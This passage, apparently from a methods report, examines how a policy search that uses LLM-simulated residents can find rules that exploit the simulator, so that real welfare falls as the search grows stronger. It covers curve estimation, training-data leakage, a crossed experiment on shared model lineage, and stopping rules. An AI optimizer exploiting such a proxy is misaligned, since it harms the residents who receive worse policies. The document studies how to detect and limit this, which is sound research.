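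Survey experiments can provide a whole curve without any new participants. Suppose researchers have measured the effects of K interventions on people. A simulator scores all K, and the "search" draws n of them at random and keeps the highest scorer. If Wᵣ is the measured effect of the intervention with the r-th highest simulated score, the average real effect at strength n is

average real effect = sum over r of Wᵣ × C(K − r, n − 1) / C(K, n)

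where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For K = 11, as in the climate experiment described earlier, the top-scoring intervention counts for 27% of the average at n = 3 and for all of it at n = 11. Noise in the measured effects does not bias the curve, because the simulator made the selection without seeing them. The curve stops at n = K, though, so it covers only weak searches, and rare exploits may be missing from the menu altogether.

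The same limit applies more strictly to past reforms. We can use them to check whether a simulator ranks ten known benefit schedules correctly, but a strong search will usually pick a schedule that no government has tried, so there is no real outcome to compare with the simulated one.

### Known answers, early results and small pilots

The measured gap will be too small if the model was trained on reports of an experiment or reform and its simulated residents merely reproduce the published effect. This leakage also breaks the independence that the menu calculation requires, because the model may have learned the published estimate, including its noise. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 simulation studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with human forecasts on new scenarios.

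The safest check uses results published after the model's training cutoff. The city can also define a complete set of scenarios, use a random part of it to choose prompts, and test on the rest. Hullman and colleagues explain that this gives a valid estimate of accuracy for that set even if the model has memorized some of the answers. The guarantee does not cover rules outside the set, where a policy search is likely to go. Leakage of results into training data would also distort comparisons of lineage, since models from different families have probably read many of the same evaluations.

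To get results sooner, the city can use a six-month survey in place of a two-year one if a rule's long-run effects already show up in the early measure. Suppose a rule with a large first payment raises well-being by 5 points after six months but by only 1 point after two years, while a steady payment raises it by 3 points at both dates. The city would then choose the wrong rule if it relied on the early survey. Simulated residents react to a rule as soon as they read it, so a stronger search may find more of these front-loaded rules, and estimates from early surveys would then place the turning point too late. The city can test for this by following its first trial groups for the full two years and checking whether the ranking of the rules changes.

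Some effects appear only when a rule covers everyone. A pilot that requires monthly forms from 400 people gives the benefit office 400 more forms a month, which its staff may be able to handle. The same rule for 20,000 people adds 20,000 forms a month, and some people could lose payments because their forms are processed late. Landlords may also raise rents when every poor household in an area has more money, but not when a few dozen do. Assigning rules to whole districts captures some of these effects but leaves fewer independent units to compare. The comparison would still miss effects that spread across the whole city, because they reach the control districts too.

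### A crossed experiment on lineage

To test whether shared lineage makes true welfare turn down sooner, researchers need two optimizers and two simulators from the same two model families, A and B. Every optimizer searches against every simulator, with the same number of candidates, at a low and a high search strength. That makes eight cells, each with winning rules to try on people. For each pairing, let F be true welfare at low n minus true welfare at high n, so that a positive F is a loss from searching harder. The extra loss of related pairs is

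extra loss = [F(A,A) + F(B,B)] / 2 − [F(A,B) + F(B,A)] / 2

This is half the interaction defined earlier for students and judges. If a simulator is easy for every optimizer to exploit, that shared effect cancels out in the same way.

Each of the eight cells has a weight of one half in the estimate of the extra loss, so the estimate's variance is 8 × ¼ = 2 times that of a single cell, the same as when comparing two groups. Detecting an extra loss of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes 392 people per cell, or 3,136 in all, before any allowance for neighbourhoods.

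The differences between searches matter more. Suppose, as before, that related optimizers write exploits at a rate of 1 in 125 and unrelated ones at 1 in 500. If the low search strength is n = 10, the number of searches needed depends heavily on the high strength, even with perfect measurements of each rule's welfare.

| High n | Extra loss of related pairs | Searches per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
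| 100 | 1.22 | 22 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 107 |

At n = 1,000, nearly every search finds an exploit regardless of who wrote the candidates, so the effect of lineage almost disappears. Researchers who chose the strongest search they could run might miss this effect. At n = 200, the experiment needs 96 rules, which is feasible in an hour-long laboratory game but hardly feasible in a year-long benefit trial.

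A positive extra loss shows that related pairs lose more welfare under the stronger search, but not necessarily that their welfare peaks earlier. To establish the order of the peaks, researchers would need a middle checkpoint. If each curve has a single peak, related pairs must peak first when their welfare falls between the low and middle checkpoints and the welfare of unrelated pairs still rises between the middle and high ones. In the exploit model, with checkpoints at 10, 25 and 50, the fall would be about 0.08 and the rise about 0.02, far too small to detect. A realistic experiment could show that related pairs have lost more by a given search strength, but researchers would have to assume a shape for the curves to infer the order of the peaks.

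Differences in capability can imitate or hide an effect of shared lineage. Suppose family A's models are stronger, lineage has no effect, and a strong optimizer is especially good at exploiting a weak simulator. True welfare might then fall by 3 points when A's optimizer searches against B's simulator and by 1 point in the other three pairings. The average loss would be 1 point within families and 2 points across them, so the estimated extra loss from shared lineage would be −1, as if shared lineage reduced the loss. Differences in ability cancel out of this comparison only when the effects of the optimizer's and the simulator's abilities are additive. Researchers could choose models of similar ability, or include several sizes from each family so that strong optimizers meet weak simulators in both related and unrelated pairs. They should also report the simulated welfare reached, as a second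 measure of search strength.

### When to stop searching

A city with a working checkpoint trial can use it to decide how far to search. It starts with a weak search, perhaps one within the KL budget that its human comparisons would support, and tries the winners on people. It then makes the search ten times stronger, tries the new winners, and compares the two averages. When it stops, it corrects the best checkpoint's estimate for selection and adopts a rule from that checkpoint.

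The city could stop only after a clear fall, or continue only after a clear rise. Suppose the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 1.5 points, including variation across both people and searches. If "clear" means a change of more than 2.47 points, chance alone would produce a clear change in a given direction 5% of the time.

| True change in welfare | Chance of stopping if a clear fall is required | Chance of stopping unless there is a clear rise |
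|---|---|---|
| +3 | under 0.1% | 36% |
| +1 | 1% | 84% |
| 0 | 5% | 95% |
| −2 | 38% | 99.9% |
| −5 | 95% | nearly 100% |

A false alarm ends a search that would still have helped. If the next checkpoint would have added one point for each of 20,000 recipients, stopping loses 20,000 point-years of well-being for every year the rule is in force. Missing a fall does less harm, as long as the city tests each new checkpoint before adopting anything. If 1,000 people spend a year under rules that are 7 points worse, the loss is 7,000 point-years plus the cost of the trial, and the city can still go back to the earlier rule. With these numbers, the city should keep searching until it sees a clear fall. However, averages can hide severe harm. If a bad rule could make participants lose their homes, it is better to require a clear rise before continuing, even though this causes many false alarms.

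Repeated checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to as much as 15% for three comparisons on a flat curve. Keeping that chance to 5% raises the threshold for a clear fall to about 3.2 points and lowers the chance of catching a 2-point fall from 38% to 21%. Comparing each new checkpoint with the best earlier one, instead of the previous one, would cause more false alarms, because the best earlier average is probably too high.

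Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, give a stopping rule with a stricter guarantee. Their "policies" are language model configurations, such as instructions and safety filters. The procedure compares configurations in pairs, concentrates on the most informative comparisons, and stops once the chance of having picked the wrong one is below a chosen level. They prove that close competitors require more comparisons however well the experiment is designed. Neighbouring checkpoints near the peak of a welfare curve are almost tied, so finding the very best one would take many more people for little gain in welfare. To detect a difference of half a point, the city would need about 25,000 people per group.

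Their procedure can also act on each comparison as it arrives, whereas the city must wait a year for each result. Testing the four checkpoints in sequence would take four years, by which time the city may have replaced both its optimizer and its simulator, and the old curve may no longer apply. Testing all four at once takes one year but exposes some residents to the policy from the strongest search before anyone knows how the policies from weaker searches turned out. A compromise is to test n = 1, 10 and 100 together and go on to n = 1,000 only if true welfare has not clearly fallen between n = 1 and n = 100.
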